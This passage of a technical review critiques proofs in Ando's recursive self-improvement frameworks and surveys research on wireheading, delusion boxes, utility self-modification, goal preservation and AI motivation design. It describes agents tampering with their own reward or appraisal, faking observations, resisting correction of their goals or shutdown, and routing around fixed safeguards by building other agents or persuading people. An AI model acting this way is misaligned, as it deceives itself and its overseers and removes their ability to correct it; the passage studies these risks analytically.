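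$$\lVert C(t_0+k)\rVert \ \ge\ \lVert C(t_0)\rVert + k\,\delta\,\Gamma$$

If $\Gamma$ is 10 and $\delta$ is 0.5, each step adds at least 5, and 100 steps add at least 500. The sum is correct, but the proof already assumes the growth, since anything that gains at least 5 at every step grows without limit. $\Gamma$ is also used both as the size of the whole context and as a minimum for the information in a single output. These are unrelated, because a large context doesn't guarantee that the next output will be informative.

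Ando tries to justify the minimum gain for one measure of information, the number of bits that compression saves. In a supporting lemma, Ando claims that compression saves at least one bit on every non-empty message, but no lossless method can do this. There are eight messages of three bits and only seven shorter ones, counting the empty message, so if all eight got shorter, two would have the same compressed version. Random messages compress worst, and N2M-RSI depends on randomness.

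A second theorem is that the loop never settles as long as the noise is random. Ando's example is a one-bit memory that copies a new random bit at every step. This memory never settles, but it never learns anything either. The theorem holds only if the noise also affects what the agent writes. If all the robot does is overwrite the same line of its diary with a zero every night, the diary stays the same however random the robot's thoughts are.

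In N2M-RSI, the quantity that grows is the size of the context. Ando later describes the model as proof that an agent can trigger "unbounded improvement", but a longer context does not necessarily make an agent more capable. Other researchers have built threshold models in which ability itself grows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves open how much more capable the next generation of AI models becomes when the current one improves by one unit. If each unit of improvement leads to a further 0.8 units, the gains shrink and the total approaches 5 units, including the first. If each leads to 1.1, every gain is larger than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise places the start of self-amplifying improvement at a boundary of stability rather than at a particular level of intelligence. N2M-RSI does not address how large the gains would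 be, because it fixes a minimum gain in advance.

### Two demonstrations of the loop

Ando ran the loop for ten iterations on Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta. Excluding a three-token header that the program added each time, the context grew by an average of 21.7 tokens per iteration with random sampling, and by 1.75 when the model always chose its most likely next token. Including the header, the context grew by about 247 tokens over the ten iterations with random sampling and about 48 without. The run shows that a model will add to its own text when asked to, and that random sampling produced longer additions, but it measured only the length of the text and not the model's ability.

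Ando concludes from this result and a related proof that switching off random sampling would serve as a kill switch. The proof assumes that the model would then produce the same string every time and that the context would stop changing. But if the program appends each copy of the string to the context, the context keeps growing. The sum in the threshold theorem also works for any outputs that contain enough information, random or not. Ando also suggests capping the size of the context, which would work. Language models already have such a cap because they can read only a limited amount of text at once.

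The second demonstration is a short program that is supposed to verify the threshold theorem numerically. Its main steps are easy to trace by hand:

1. The value $c$ starts at 0, and the threshold is 10.
2. At each of 200 steps, the program draws a random number $n$, which is 0 or 1.
3. If $c$ is at most 10, the program replaces $c$ with $n$.
4. If $c$ is above 10, the program replaces $c$ with $n + 1$.

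After the first step, $c$ is 0 or 1. This is below the threshold, so every later step replaces it with 0 or 1 again, and it never gets near 10. Starting above the threshold doesn't help, because a value of 50 would drop to 1 or 2 at the next step and then to 0 or 1. The program replaces the old value when it should add to it. If this were corrected, the value would grow by an average of 0.5 per step below the threshold and 1.5 above it, but only because the program never subtracts anything, so the growth it was meant to verify would be built into it.

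### When an EG-MRSI agent rewrites itself

EG-MRSI adds an emotional condition to the informational one, but whether the emotional condition holds doesn't depend on the agent's situation. The emotion gradient is always a positive multiple of the fixed weights $w$, so the condition holds either always or never, depending on how one reads "positive". Ando writes that low or negative gradients stall self-modification, but no state of the agent produces a negative gradient under either reading.

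One lemma is meant to show that the emotional drive keeps coming back. Part of it states that, beyond some minimum length, the emotion potential never falls as the metacognitive vector gets longer. But error also lengthens the vector. When a confident, accurate robot becomes confident and wrong, its vector lengthens from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0) and its reward drops from 26.7 to 3.45. The proof also assumes that the vector moves along the gradient, whereas in the design the agent recomputes it from each outcome. The lemma is unnecessary anyway, because the basic potential is always positive. Its minimum is 0.567, for an agent with no confidence, maximum error and no novelty.

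The trigger theorem states that a rewrite occurs if and only if the gradient is positive and the agent's state holds more than $\Gamma$ of information about the outcome. This is mostly a design rule, since the proof appeals to what the framework "stipulates". The theorem also conflates the true amount of information with the agent's estimate of it. The estimate is a lower bound, so a high estimate guarantees enough information, but the estimate can be low even when the state holds enough. The overconfident robot from the earlier example is a counterexample, because its state holds enough information but its estimate is too low for a rewrite.

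The lower threshold for changes to the learning algorithm, $\Gamma/(1+\epsilon)^2$, contradicts the trigger theorem. With $\Gamma = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, this threshold is 0.025. If the robot's state holds 0.05 bits, it is above the threshold, so the operator should start restructuring how the robot learns. But 0.05 is below $\Gamma$, so under the trigger theorem the operator should not be active at all.

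Ando also states that an agent, whatever state it starts in, has some chance of meeting the trigger condition infinitely often. Whether this is true depends on the world as well as the agent. If every glass has a 50% chance of slipping and nothing about the glass indicates whether it will, no state holds any information about the outcome, so the robot never reaches 0.1 bits and never rewrites itself.

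### The guaranteed gain from each rewrite

The most important lemma in the paper states that every rewrite with a positive gradient makes the agent more capable. Ando relies on it in place of an acceptance gate, and several later proofs depend on it. If $C(h)$ is the agent's ability in state $h$, the lemma is

$$C\bigl(M_\theta(h, v, \epsilon)\bigr) - C(h) \ \ge\ \gamma\,\epsilon, \qquad \gamma = \beta / L_M$$

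The constants $\beta$ and $L_M$ come from an assumption called *Lipschitz continuity*. Ability is Lipschitz with constant $\beta$ if

$$|C(h) - C(h')| \ \le\ \beta\,\lVert h - h'\rVert$$

for any two states. In words, a small change in the state can cause only a small change in ability. The operator $M_\theta$ satisfies a similar condition with constant $L_M$, at least for states that are close together.

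The proof has two steps, and neither works. Ando first concludes that the operator must move the state by at least $\epsilon/L_M$. But the condition on the operator limits how far apart two states can end up after a rewrite, and doesn't require either to move. An operator that returns every state unchanged meets it. Ando then concludes that moving the state must raise ability by a minimum amount. But Lipschitz continuity only limits how much ability can change for a given move, so it can't guarantee a minimum.

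A constant measure of ability refutes the lemma. Suppose the robot holds on to 70% of glasses in every state. The difference in ability between any two states is 0, so the Lipschitz condition holds with $\beta = 1$. With $L_M = 1$ and the default starting gradient of 2.9, the lemma implies an improvement of at least 2.9, but the actual improvement is 0. The same assumptions also allow rewrites that reduce ability. If ability is a number $h$ and each rewrite subtracts $\epsilon$ from it, both constants are again 1, and ability falls by $\epsilon$ when, under the lemma, it should rise by that amount.

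The lemma also conflicts with Ando's own example of an ability measure, expected accuracy on a task, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The length of the gradient is at least 1.1 even after clipping. Even if $\gamma$ were only 0.01, each rewrite would add at least 1.1 percentage points, and the robot's accuracy would exceed 100% by the 91st rewrite.

### Reward that rises while ability need not

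One of the results about reward is nearly right. Ando states that the agent's total reward is a *submartingale*, meaning that its expected next value is never below its present one. This holds whenever the expected outside reward is at least −5.67. Outside reward has a weight of 0.1, so at −5.67 it contributes −0.567, which exactly offsets the minimum emotional reward of 0.567.

But the total also rises for an agent that is failing. Suppose the robot has no confidence and the largest possible error, and breaks a glass at every step for an outside reward of −1. At each step, it gains 0.567 from the emotion potential and loses 0.1 for the glass. After 1,000 broken glasses, its total reward is about 467.

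The theorem on growth in ability adds this total to the agent's ability:

$$Z_t = C(h_t) + \lambda \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \tilde R_k$$

Here $\tilde R_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. Ando states that $Z_t$ settles at a finite value. Ando first tries to show that $Z_t$ never falls on average, which would make it a submartingale, but then calls it a *supermartingale*, a quantity that never rises on average, and applies a convergence theorem for supermartingales. A supermartingale that can't go below zero must eventually settle. But a submartingale can rise forever, as $Z_t$ does in the example of the broken glasses, however small $\lambda$ is.

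Ando infers from the supposed convergence that the agent's total loss of ability is finite, so its ability either settles at a limit or rises to infinity. But a rewrite that keeps switching the robot between a good grip and a bad one can satisfy the Lipschitz conditions while its losses add up without limit. Even if the theorem were true, it would not establish unbounded growth, because a robot that stopped improving would also satisfy its conclusion.

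### Limits on the agent's state and its tolls

Ando also states that clipping the gradient keeps the agent's state within a fixed distance of zero. Suppose the cap $K_{\max}$ is 3.9, as in the earlier example, and the constants $\beta$ and $L_M$ are both 1. An agent whose state starts within 3.9 of zero should then always stay within 7.8 of it.

Clipping limits the size of each update but not the sum of the updates. Consider an operator that adds the clipped gradient to three entries of the state. It satisfies the Lipschitz condition with $L_M = 1$. The gradient always points in the same direction, so the updates never cancel, and its length is at least 1.1. If the state starts at zero, it is at least 8.8 from zero after eight rewrites, which is outside the supposed limit.

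If the limit held, it would rule out unbounded growth in ability. A state that starts within 3.9 of zero and stays within 7.8 can never be more than 11.7 from where it began, so with $\beta = 1$ the agent's ability could never exceed its starting level by more than 11.7. The stability result is therefore incompatible with the possibility that ability rises to infinity, although the two appear one after the other.

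The regulatory tolls, which can only rise, have a similar problem. If a single toll can grow by at most $\eta_{\max}$ per step, the supposed guarantee is that the chance of its ever rising by more than $x$ is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2x^2}{\eta_{\max}^2}\right)$$

Suppose the toll grows by 1% of its critical threshold at every step. The formula gives a chance of $e^{-5000}$, effectively zero, that the toll ever rises by more than half the threshold. In fact, it is certain to do so after 51 steps. The proof uses a standard inequality for random fluctuations around an expected path, but it assumes that the expected path itself stays within the limit, which is what it needed to prove.

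Two other errors matter less. One lemma bounds the probability that the gradient exceeds the cap by a proportion $d$, then lets $d$ shrink to 0 and concludes that the gradient never exceeds the cap. With simple constants, the bound is $e^{-d^2}$, which is 0.37 for $d = 1$ and 0.99 for $d = 0.1$. It approaches 1 as $d$ approaches 0, so it excludes nothing. The mistake is harmless because the agent clips the gradient anyway. Ando also gives an upper bound for meaning-conversion efficiency, which would be 1 bit for an agent predicting whether a glass slips. But the robot that gained 0.1 bits with its camera off scored 10, because its gain was divided by a very small constant. The tanh function limits how much this error affects the reward.

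Ando combines several of these results into a "safety invariant", the claim that five quantities never leave a safe region: the gradient cap, the tolls, the weight of outside reward, the delayed-gratification total and the baseline bonus. The cap and the weight are constant once the agent is running, and the bonus variable is always 0 or 1. The delayed-gratification total is bounded because the basic reward is. But the tolls can grow past any limit. Even a correct proof would not limit the harm the agent could cause, because none of the five quantities measures what it does to anyone.

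### An endless supply of goals

The only result that Ando labels an "unbounded growth guarantee" is the claim that the number of goals the agent accepts rises to infinity. In the design, a goal must be expected to bring improvement and must also satisfy the external utility oracle, but the proof addresses only the improvement condition.

This omission makes the result false. Suppose the robot proposes picking the neighbour's lock at every step, and the oracle rejects it every time. A proposal counts as new if the agent has not already *accepted* that goal, so the same rejected idea satisfies the novelty assumption forever, while the list of accepted goals never grows. The guarantee could hold here only if lock-picking were eventually accepted through the stored goals, which the agent rechecks only for improvement.

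The proof also assumes that a goal that would bring too little improvement now will bring enough later, because the agent's ability keeps increasing. But the test measures how much the next rewrite would help, not how much the agent has already improved. As the robot gets close to perfect at carrying plates, each new rewrite helps less, so the goal "carry plates" becomes harder to accept.

### What it would take to repair the proofs

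Most of these results have a version that is true, though it requires a further assumption and usually establishes less.

| Result | Change that would repair it | What the repaired version would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Require the emotion potential to have risen since the last step, and use the agent's own estimate of its information | Rewrites follow a rise in the potential |
| Threshold for deep rewrites | Multiply $\Gamma$ by $(1+\epsilon)^2$ instead of dividing | Deep rewrites need more information than shallow ones |
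| Gain from each rewrite | Keep only rewrites that raise measured ability | Every accepted rewrite helps, but there may be none |
| Convergence of ability | Never accept a loss, and give ability a maximum | Ability settles at some level |
| Limit on the state | Shrink the state by 10% before each push | With a cap of 3.9, the state stays within 39 of zero |
| Limit on tolls | Let each toll fade by 10% per step | A toll that grows by 1% per step levels off at 10% of its threshold |
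| Endless goals | Assume a fixed chance at each step of a never-proposed goal that passes both filters | The list grows forever, though the goals need not get harder |

Some repairs have drawbacks. If the toll fades over time, an agent can misbehave indefinitely as long as it does so slowly. Multiplying the threshold could prevent deep rewrites altogether. With $\Gamma = 0.1$ and a gradient of 3.9, the robot would need 2.4 bits of information about whether a glass will slip, but the outcome contains at most 1.

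The repair to the guaranteed gain is the most useful because it restores the acceptance gate that EG-MRSI lacks. No gate can be perfect, though. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. The robot could still compare its results on 100 grasps before and after a rewrite, but the rewrite might have made it worse at something the test left out.

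The repaired versions also show that ability cannot grow without limit while the state stays bounded, as long as ability is Lipschitz. Unlimited growth is also impossible when ability means accuracy. A robot that starts at 80% and never accepts a loss can gain at most 20 percentage points in total, however many times it rewrites itself. To prove unlimited growth, Ando would need a measure of ability with no maximum and a reason why the gains don't shrink too fast, which N2M-RSI supplied by assumption.

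Other formal work suggests that unbounded growth is hard to justify. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a result showing that, under certain modelling assumptions, no amount of internal revision produces the qualitative jump in capability that many accounts of self-improvement rely on. It also describes an argument that language models can't improve without limit by training on their own outputs unless they receive a continuing signal from outside or build symbolic models. But a limit on ability wouldn't by itself make a robot safe, because the robot could stop improving and still be far more capable than its owner.

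## Agents that can change their own reward or goals

A very capable robot's behavior depends on its goals, and a robot that can rewrite itself may be able to change them. Theorists have made two opposite predictions about such agents: that they will tamper with their reward until it is trivially easy to earn, or that they will protect their goals from every change, including corrections by their owners. Each prediction seems right for some agents, and which one applies depends mainly on how the agent judges its own future.

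### The delusion box

The word "wireheading" comes from experiments on rats. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, describes the original one, from 1954, in which a rat could push a bar to send current into the reward centre of its brain. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, devised a counterpart for AI, a *delusion box* that sits between the agent and the world and can alter what the agent observes. With every action, the agent also sends the box a small program $d_t$. If the world produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

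$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. But with such a box on its camera, the household robot could drop a glass and see the glass land safely in the rack.

Ring and Orseau considered four ideal agents, each able to work out the best action in any situation and each with its own measure of success. A *reinforcement-learning* agent receives its reward, a number from 0 to 1, as part of what it observes, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Suppose it thinks the box exists with probability $p$ and would earn $\bar r$ per step by honest work. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step, while ignoring it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. The agent will therefore use the box once

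$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

The agent needs to be 67% sure that the box exists if honest work earns 0.5, and 91% sure if it earns 0.9. Doing well at honest work delays the tampering but doesn't prevent it, because an agent that explores can become sure enough.

A *goal-seeking* agent succeeds once its observations match its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If real success takes seven steps and the box can fake it in two, the agent will use the box once it believes there is about a 3% chance that the box exists. A *prediction-seeking* agent, which wants to foresee its next observation, will have the box show something perfectly regular because that is easy to predict.

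Only the *knowledge-seeking* agent does not keep using the box. Orseau designed it to explore its world as thoroughly as possible without a teacher (*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, 2011). It starts with a huge set of possible worlds and gains utility from observations that rule some of them out. The box displays only what the agent put there, so the agent can't use the display to rule out anything about the kitchen. The agent might try the box to find out how it works, but after that the box only hides things the agent could learn.

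Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. This seems to overrate such agents. They model the world as a deterministic program, so every new frame of television static rules out more possible worlds and counts as knowledge. A knowledge-seeking robot also has no reason to keep glasses intact, and might learn a great deal by breaking them.

Ring and Orseau also considered what happens when the world can change the agent's code. If an agent has a box that always shows full reward, the only remaining threat to that reward is that someone will rewrite the agent. They argue that, in a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its own code. It can fake the reward and still observe everything else, so it would see its owner reaching for the off switch. The goal-seeking and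 prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which leaves them partly blind to such threats. Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with supporting arguments, not theorems, but the argument is enough to show that a wireheading robot is not necessarily harmless.

### Three ways to value the future

Whereas the delusion box changes what an agent observes, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that change themselves. In the paper's example, a chess program sends its moves through a text interface. A bug lets the program type a command instead of a move and replace its *utility function*, the rule that scores outcomes, with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Everitt and colleagues call this hedonistic self-modification and keep "wireheading" for tampering with inputs, but both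 raise a reward signal directly.

Whether the program will type the command depends on how it calculates the value of doing so. Let $u_t$ be its present utility function and $u_{t+1}$ the one it would have after the change. Let $\pi$ be its present policy and $\pi_{t+1}$ its policy after the change. The three agents that Everitt and colleagues compare value an action as follows, where $V$ is the value of everything that comes later:

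$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:}\quad & Q = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\,] \\
\text{Ignorant:}\quad & Q = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_t + \gamma V^{\pi}\,] \\
\text{Realistic:}\quad & Q = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_t + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\,]
\end{aligned}
$$

The hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes it will keep behaving as it does now. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function but takes into account that it will behave differently if it is changed.

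Suppose the household robot's utility is the share of glasses it doesn't drop, currently 70%, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If it switched to a utility function that always returns 1, it would have no reason to be careful, and the share of glasses it doesn't drop might fall to 20% from the next step on. The table shows how each agent would value the two options.

| Agent | Keep the utility function | Switch to "always 1" | Choice |
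|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 7 | 10 | Switch |
| Ignorant | 7 | 7 | Either |
| Realistic | 7 | 2.5 | Keep |

Everitt and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. For a hedonistic agent, changing its utility function to "always 1" is optimal, since nothing can score higher. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, its actions will remain optimal under its original utility function even if it later modifies its policy.

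The result does not require the designer to punish self-modification. This is useful because some changes are worth making, such as one that speeds up the robot's calculations without altering its behaviour. But the theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's utility function and its beliefs about the world do not depend on which modifications it has made.
- Its initial policy is already the best possible one under the realistic way of valuing the future.
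- It knows what each modification would do to it.

The last two conditions are the hardest to meet. A real robot's policy is merely good, and the robot often can't tell what a rewrite will do before trying it. The guarantee also covers only situations the agent actually reaches, so a new policy might contain terrible instructions for situations the agent never expects to meet.

Even a perfectly realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct its utility function if they gave it the wrong one. If they meant it to refine its utility function as it learned, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove a built-in habit of exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run. The theorem also doesn't cover changes to the agent's inputs, so a realistic chess program with a utility function based on reported wins might still tamper with the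 program that reports them.

### How an EG-MRSI agent could tamper with its appraisal

EG-MRSI is hedonistic by this classification. Its agent chooses a policy to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, each of which depends on the appraisal the agent is using at the time. Ando defines this policy to include the mapping $\Lambda$, which produces the metacognitive vector, so the agent may adjust its appraisal to get a more favourable one.

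The best mapping by this standard would always output full confidence, no error and full novelty, whatever the robot experienced. The robot would then receive the maximum reward at every step, about 16 times what it would get for being confident and accurate in a familiar kitchen. Ando requires $\Lambda$ to be bounded and Lipschitz, but a constant mapping satisfies both conditions. The information threshold wouldn't prevent this either, because it controls only when the agent may rewrite itself, not what it rewrites.

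The robot could also inflate its confidence without changing $\Lambda$. When confidence was measured as a margin, the robot's 70% forecast for a wine glass gave a confidence of 0.4. If a rewrite multiplied the raw scores behind that forecast by 10, the forecast would rise to 99.98% and the confidence to almost 1. The robot would still predict the same outcome for every glass and be wrong just as often. Its information estimate would then fall below the threshold, blocking further rewrites, including any that could correct the overconfidence.

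The robot could also use a delusion box, which would let it choose its own camera images. It could schedule mostly mugs for one day and mostly wine glasses for the next. It would predict every image correctly because it had written the schedule, but the change in the mix could still register as novelty.

Whether a real agent would find these shortcuts depends on how it searches for rewrites, which Ando does not specify. The constant mapping might be hard to find by making small changes. Overconfidence would be easier to find, because each small increase in confidence raises the reward a little.

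Several changes to the design would help, although none of them blocks every route:

- *Protecting the appraisal.* If $\Lambda$ and the reward formula were outside the agent's write access, it could not install a constant mapping. It could still inflate its raw scores or fake its inputs.
- *Scoring forecasts against outcomes.* Ando's information estimate already falls when the robot is overconfident. If it replaced the confidence term in the reward, inflating the scores would cost the robot reward. This works only if the outcomes are real.
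- *Judging rewrites by the present appraisal.* A realistic agent would predict that a constant mapping would leave it no better at handling glasses, and reject it. But it would also preserve the present formula's flaws, including its higher reward for being confident and wrong than for being accurate and unsure.

Blocking the delusion box requires a different kind of reward. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that an agent first infer a model of the world from its actions and observations, then compute its utility from that model instead of directly from what it observes. For example, Hibbard's dogs are out of sight, but Hibbard believes they are resting in the kitchen and cares about how they really are. Watching a film changes what Hibbard sees without changing this belief about the dogs.

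A robot built this way would base its reward on how many unbroken glasses are in the cupboard according to its model. If it dropped a glass and used the box to show itself an intact one, its model would include that it had programmed the box, so the glass would still count as broken. Hibbard shows that this works in two simple examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents.

The approach depends on an accurate model, and it is difficult for the designer, who has to describe a "glass" before knowing how the robot will represent one. If nothing in the learned model matches the description, the agent fails. The approach would also be hard to apply to EG-MRSI, where the reward is based on the agent's confidence and errors rather than the state of the kitchen. An engineer could have the model estimate how often the robot's forecasts had actually come true, but the robot would then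 also need an accurate model of itself.

### Why an agent might protect its goals

The realistic agent's refusal to change its utility function was an informal argument before it was a theorem. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would try to preserve its goals. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent chooses the actions that it expects to do most for its present goal.
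2. Rewriting itself is one of those actions, and a rewrite affects everything the agent does afterwards.
3. The agent can predict that a later version of itself will pursue whatever goal that version has.
4. A version with a different goal would do less for the present one.

So the agent will avoid changing its goal and try to stop anyone else from changing it. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The change would be a disaster by the standard of its original goal. Omohundro similarly expects a chess-playing robot to resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off.

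Omohundro gives three exceptions, all of which arise because the utility function is itself stored somewhere in the world. An agent might have the strange goal of having a different goal. It might delete part of a very large utility function to save storage. Or it might give itself a desire for revenge and tell its rivals, because a credible threat could deter them from attacking.

Omohundro argues that wireheading, which looks like a much larger exception, depends on how the designer formulates the goal. A chess robot can simply increase the number in its record of wins if its goal is to make that number as large as possible, but doing so achieves nothing if its goal is to win games. Everitt and colleagues state the condition more precisely. An agent has no reason to protect its goal if it is hedonistic, meaning it does not judge changes by its present goal, or ignorant, meaning it does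 not foresee that a later version will behave differently.

The argument is also about tendencies, which an abstract for *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, describes as present "unless explicitly counteracted". Three features of emotion-driven agents might weaken these tendencies even if no one deliberately tries to.

Such agents usually have several drives, as in MicroPsi, and the balance among them shifts. Suppose a rewrite would gain the household robot 5 points' worth of extra charge but make it break 20 points' worth of glasses. When its battery is nearly empty, the robot might give charge a weight of 0.9 and glasses a weight of 0.1. The rewrite then scores $0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 20 = 2.5$, so the robot accepts it. With a full battery and the weights reversed, the same rewrite scores −17.5. Because its priorities shift like this, the robot has no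 settled goal to protect, and an hour of low charge could lead it to make a permanent change.

Omohundro expects agents to eliminate such inconsistency. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles forever without ever being better off. Rivals can exploit inconsistent preferences, so a self-improving agent has a reason to find and remove them first. It would then have a single consistent utility function, which it would protect. This is plausible in the long run, but it doesn't determine which utility function the agent would end up with. If the robot made its preferences consistent while its battery was low, it might permanently value charge over glasses.

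Real agents also have limited reasoning ability, so they can fail to protect their goals even when they try. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of altering the robot's goals without the robot noticing, there is about a 63% chance that this happens at least once in 100 rewrites. Omohundro's argument would then apply to the altered goals, and the robot would protect them. Because of this risk, Omohundro expects self-improving systems to study themselves carefully before making changes, which would make such accidents less likely but still possible.

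An EG-MRSI agent keeps generating goals and never drops one it has accepted, but its original goals could lose most of their influence as the list grows. If the agent divided its effort equally, each goal would receive a tenth of its effort when there were 10 goals and a ten-thousandth when there were 10,000. Ando's reward formula also never refers to the accepted goals, so if the agent did protect something, it would probably be the formula rather than the list.

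### Goals about how goals may change

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, tries to design stable agents that can still change nearly everything about themselves. A *metagoal* is a goal about the agent's other goals. A goal-stability metagoal steers the agent towards a state where its main goals no longer change much. A metagoal for *moderated goal evolution* lets them keep changing, but only gradually.

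Goertzel prefers giving the system a metagoal over locking part of it, adding guardrails or having AI systems guard one another. Goertzel argues that an adaptable system will often find ways around its fixed parts, and that it could persuade, bribe or bargain with people to change parts it can't change itself. AI guards help only if their own motives are suitable. A metagoal would instead be one of the system's own goals.

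The mathematics concerns *fixed points*, which are states that a process leaves unchanged. If $F$ is the process that turns one version of the agent into the next, a fixed point is a version $x^*$ for which $F(x^*) = x^*$. The Contraction Mapping Theorem applies when $F$ brings any two possible versions closer together by at least a certain factor:

$$d(F(x), F(y)) \le c\,d(x, y), \qquad c < 1$$

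Here $d$ measures how different two versions are. By the theorem, there is then exactly one fixed point, and repeated rewriting leads towards it from any starting point. The theorem also limits how far the agent can drift. If the first rewrite changes the robot's goals by 0.1 on some scale and $c$ is 0.5, the total change cannot exceed $0.1/(1-c) = 0.2$. If $c$ is 0.9, the limit is 1.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a good fixed point. If every rewrite halves the weight that the robot gives to unbroken glasses, the process is a contraction with $c = 0.5$, and its fixed point is a robot that doesn't care about glasses. The limit on total drift is therefore useful only if it is small and the initial goals were sound. Goertzel must also explain why a real agent's rewriting would be a contraction. He aims only for this to hold on average, with the agent modelled as a probability distribution over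 its possible states.

For moderated evolution, Goertzel also uses Schauder's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point under weaker conditions but gives no general method for finding it. Approximate versions find a point that $F$ moves by less than some chosen distance. Finding such a point requires a more global search, in which the agent considers larger jumps. Goertzel argues that this search would give the agent a high degree of self-understanding as a side effect.

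Small changes can add up to a large one. If each rewrite could reduce the robot's concern for glasses by at most 1%, as little as about 37% of it could remain after 100 rewrites, and less than 1% after 500. In the most flexible versions of Goertzel's scheme, the metagoal and even the measure of change may also evolve, so the robot could pass every test of gradual change while the meaning of "gradual" shifted.

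Goertzel acknowledges that the proofs are rough sketches, that the approach will not give absolute guarantees, and that the problem has no fully general and realistic solution. He suggests combining several metagoals, for instance by letting goals evolve when the agent understands its situation well and holding them steady when it is too uncertain. The proposal clearly explains what stability could mean, but not yet how to build a stable agent.

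### Moral emotions that an agent cannot edit

Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, takes almost the opposite approach. Waser wants to give an AI moral emotions that it can't modify, much as people can't simply switch off guilt or shame. These emotions could overrule the agent's calculations, because clever reasoning can justify selfish behaviour. Waser thinks that people's moral sense, rather than their rationality, usually restrains them.

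Waser draws support from Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that rated its own rules of thumb. One rule earned nearly the highest possible rating by listing itself as a co-discoverer of other rules' valuable ideas. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, eventually added a small core of code that the rest of the program could not change.

Waser takes the content of the emotions from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who defines morality by its function of restraining selfishness and making cooperation possible. Waser proposes to measure how an action affects other individuals' ability to pursue things that almost everyone needs, such as survival, self-improvement, community and protection from fraud. If the household robot took the neighbours' electricity to charge its battery, their loss would count against the action, even if the robot benefited greatly. One unbreakable emotional rule would be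 that no agent should want to be without equals, because an agent with unmatched power could do harm that outweighed the benefits of its abilities.

Waser disagrees with Omohundro's view that AI systems will behave like sociopaths unless they have explicit goals to the contrary, because an intelligent agent with enough foresight will realise that it needs other people's cooperation. In Waser's view, selfishness works only until people turn against the agent. Waser acknowledges the objection that a sufficiently powerful AI would have nothing to fear from them, but still expects cooperation to win in the end because many diverse agents do better than a single immense one. However, Waser concedes that a badly designed AI could be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem.

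Fixed emotions would stop an agent from installing the constant appraisal that EG-MRSI permits. But Omohundro anticipated a similar safeguard, and argues that a system designed to feel nauseous at the thought of changing its own code would treat the nausea as a problem to solve, perhaps by building another agent to make the change. Waser could reply that an agent with genuine guilt would feel guilty about the workaround too. The agent would then have to feel guilty about every workaround, including ones that nobody had thought of. Waser presents a design without a formula for the moral measure, so it is unknown how well such an emotion could work.

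### The dispute over machines that love us

Even an emotion that an agent can't change will guide it badly if the wrong things trigger that emotion. Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this problem for years. In a 2001 article on superintelligent machines, Hibbard proposed that their "primary, innate emotion" should be "unconditional love for all humans". Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines learned into more complex machines as an emotional value, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. The complex machines would also learn to predict which actions would make people happy.

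Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, criticised the proposal in a 2006 draft book chapter. He argued that a machine with such a reward might count a tiny picture of a smiling face as a smile. If it were powerful enough, it could fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces instead of making anyone happy.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) gave two main answers to Yudkowsky. He argued that Yudkowsky had treated reinforcement learning as a particular kind of neural network, when it is a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them. He also said that Yudkowsky's scenario seemed contradictory, because it required a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face.

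Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, an email to several discussion lists, replied that the reward code determines the machine's motives, so the machine does not check the code against the designers' intention and reject it if the two differ. Early in its development, the machine can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody has a chance to teach it that they don't count. Once it can make them, the vast number of smiles it had made would outweigh people's frowns.

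In a later essay, *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky explained why training examples can't determine what counts as a smile. Suppose a detector notes whether the mouth turns up, whether the face is made of skin and whether it is moving. There are 8 combinations of these features, and $2^8 = 256$ ways to sort the combinations into smiles and non-smiles. If the training photos include only 5 of the combinations, 8 of those ways still fit every photo. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels wide and high has 65,536 pixels, so there are vastly more ways to sort such pictures. Which way the machine learns depends on how it generalises, and it may generalise differently from the people who labelled the photos.

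Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The photos with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather instead. Yudkowsky admits that the story may not be true. His logical point doesn't depend on it, but the story isn't evidence of how often such failures happen.

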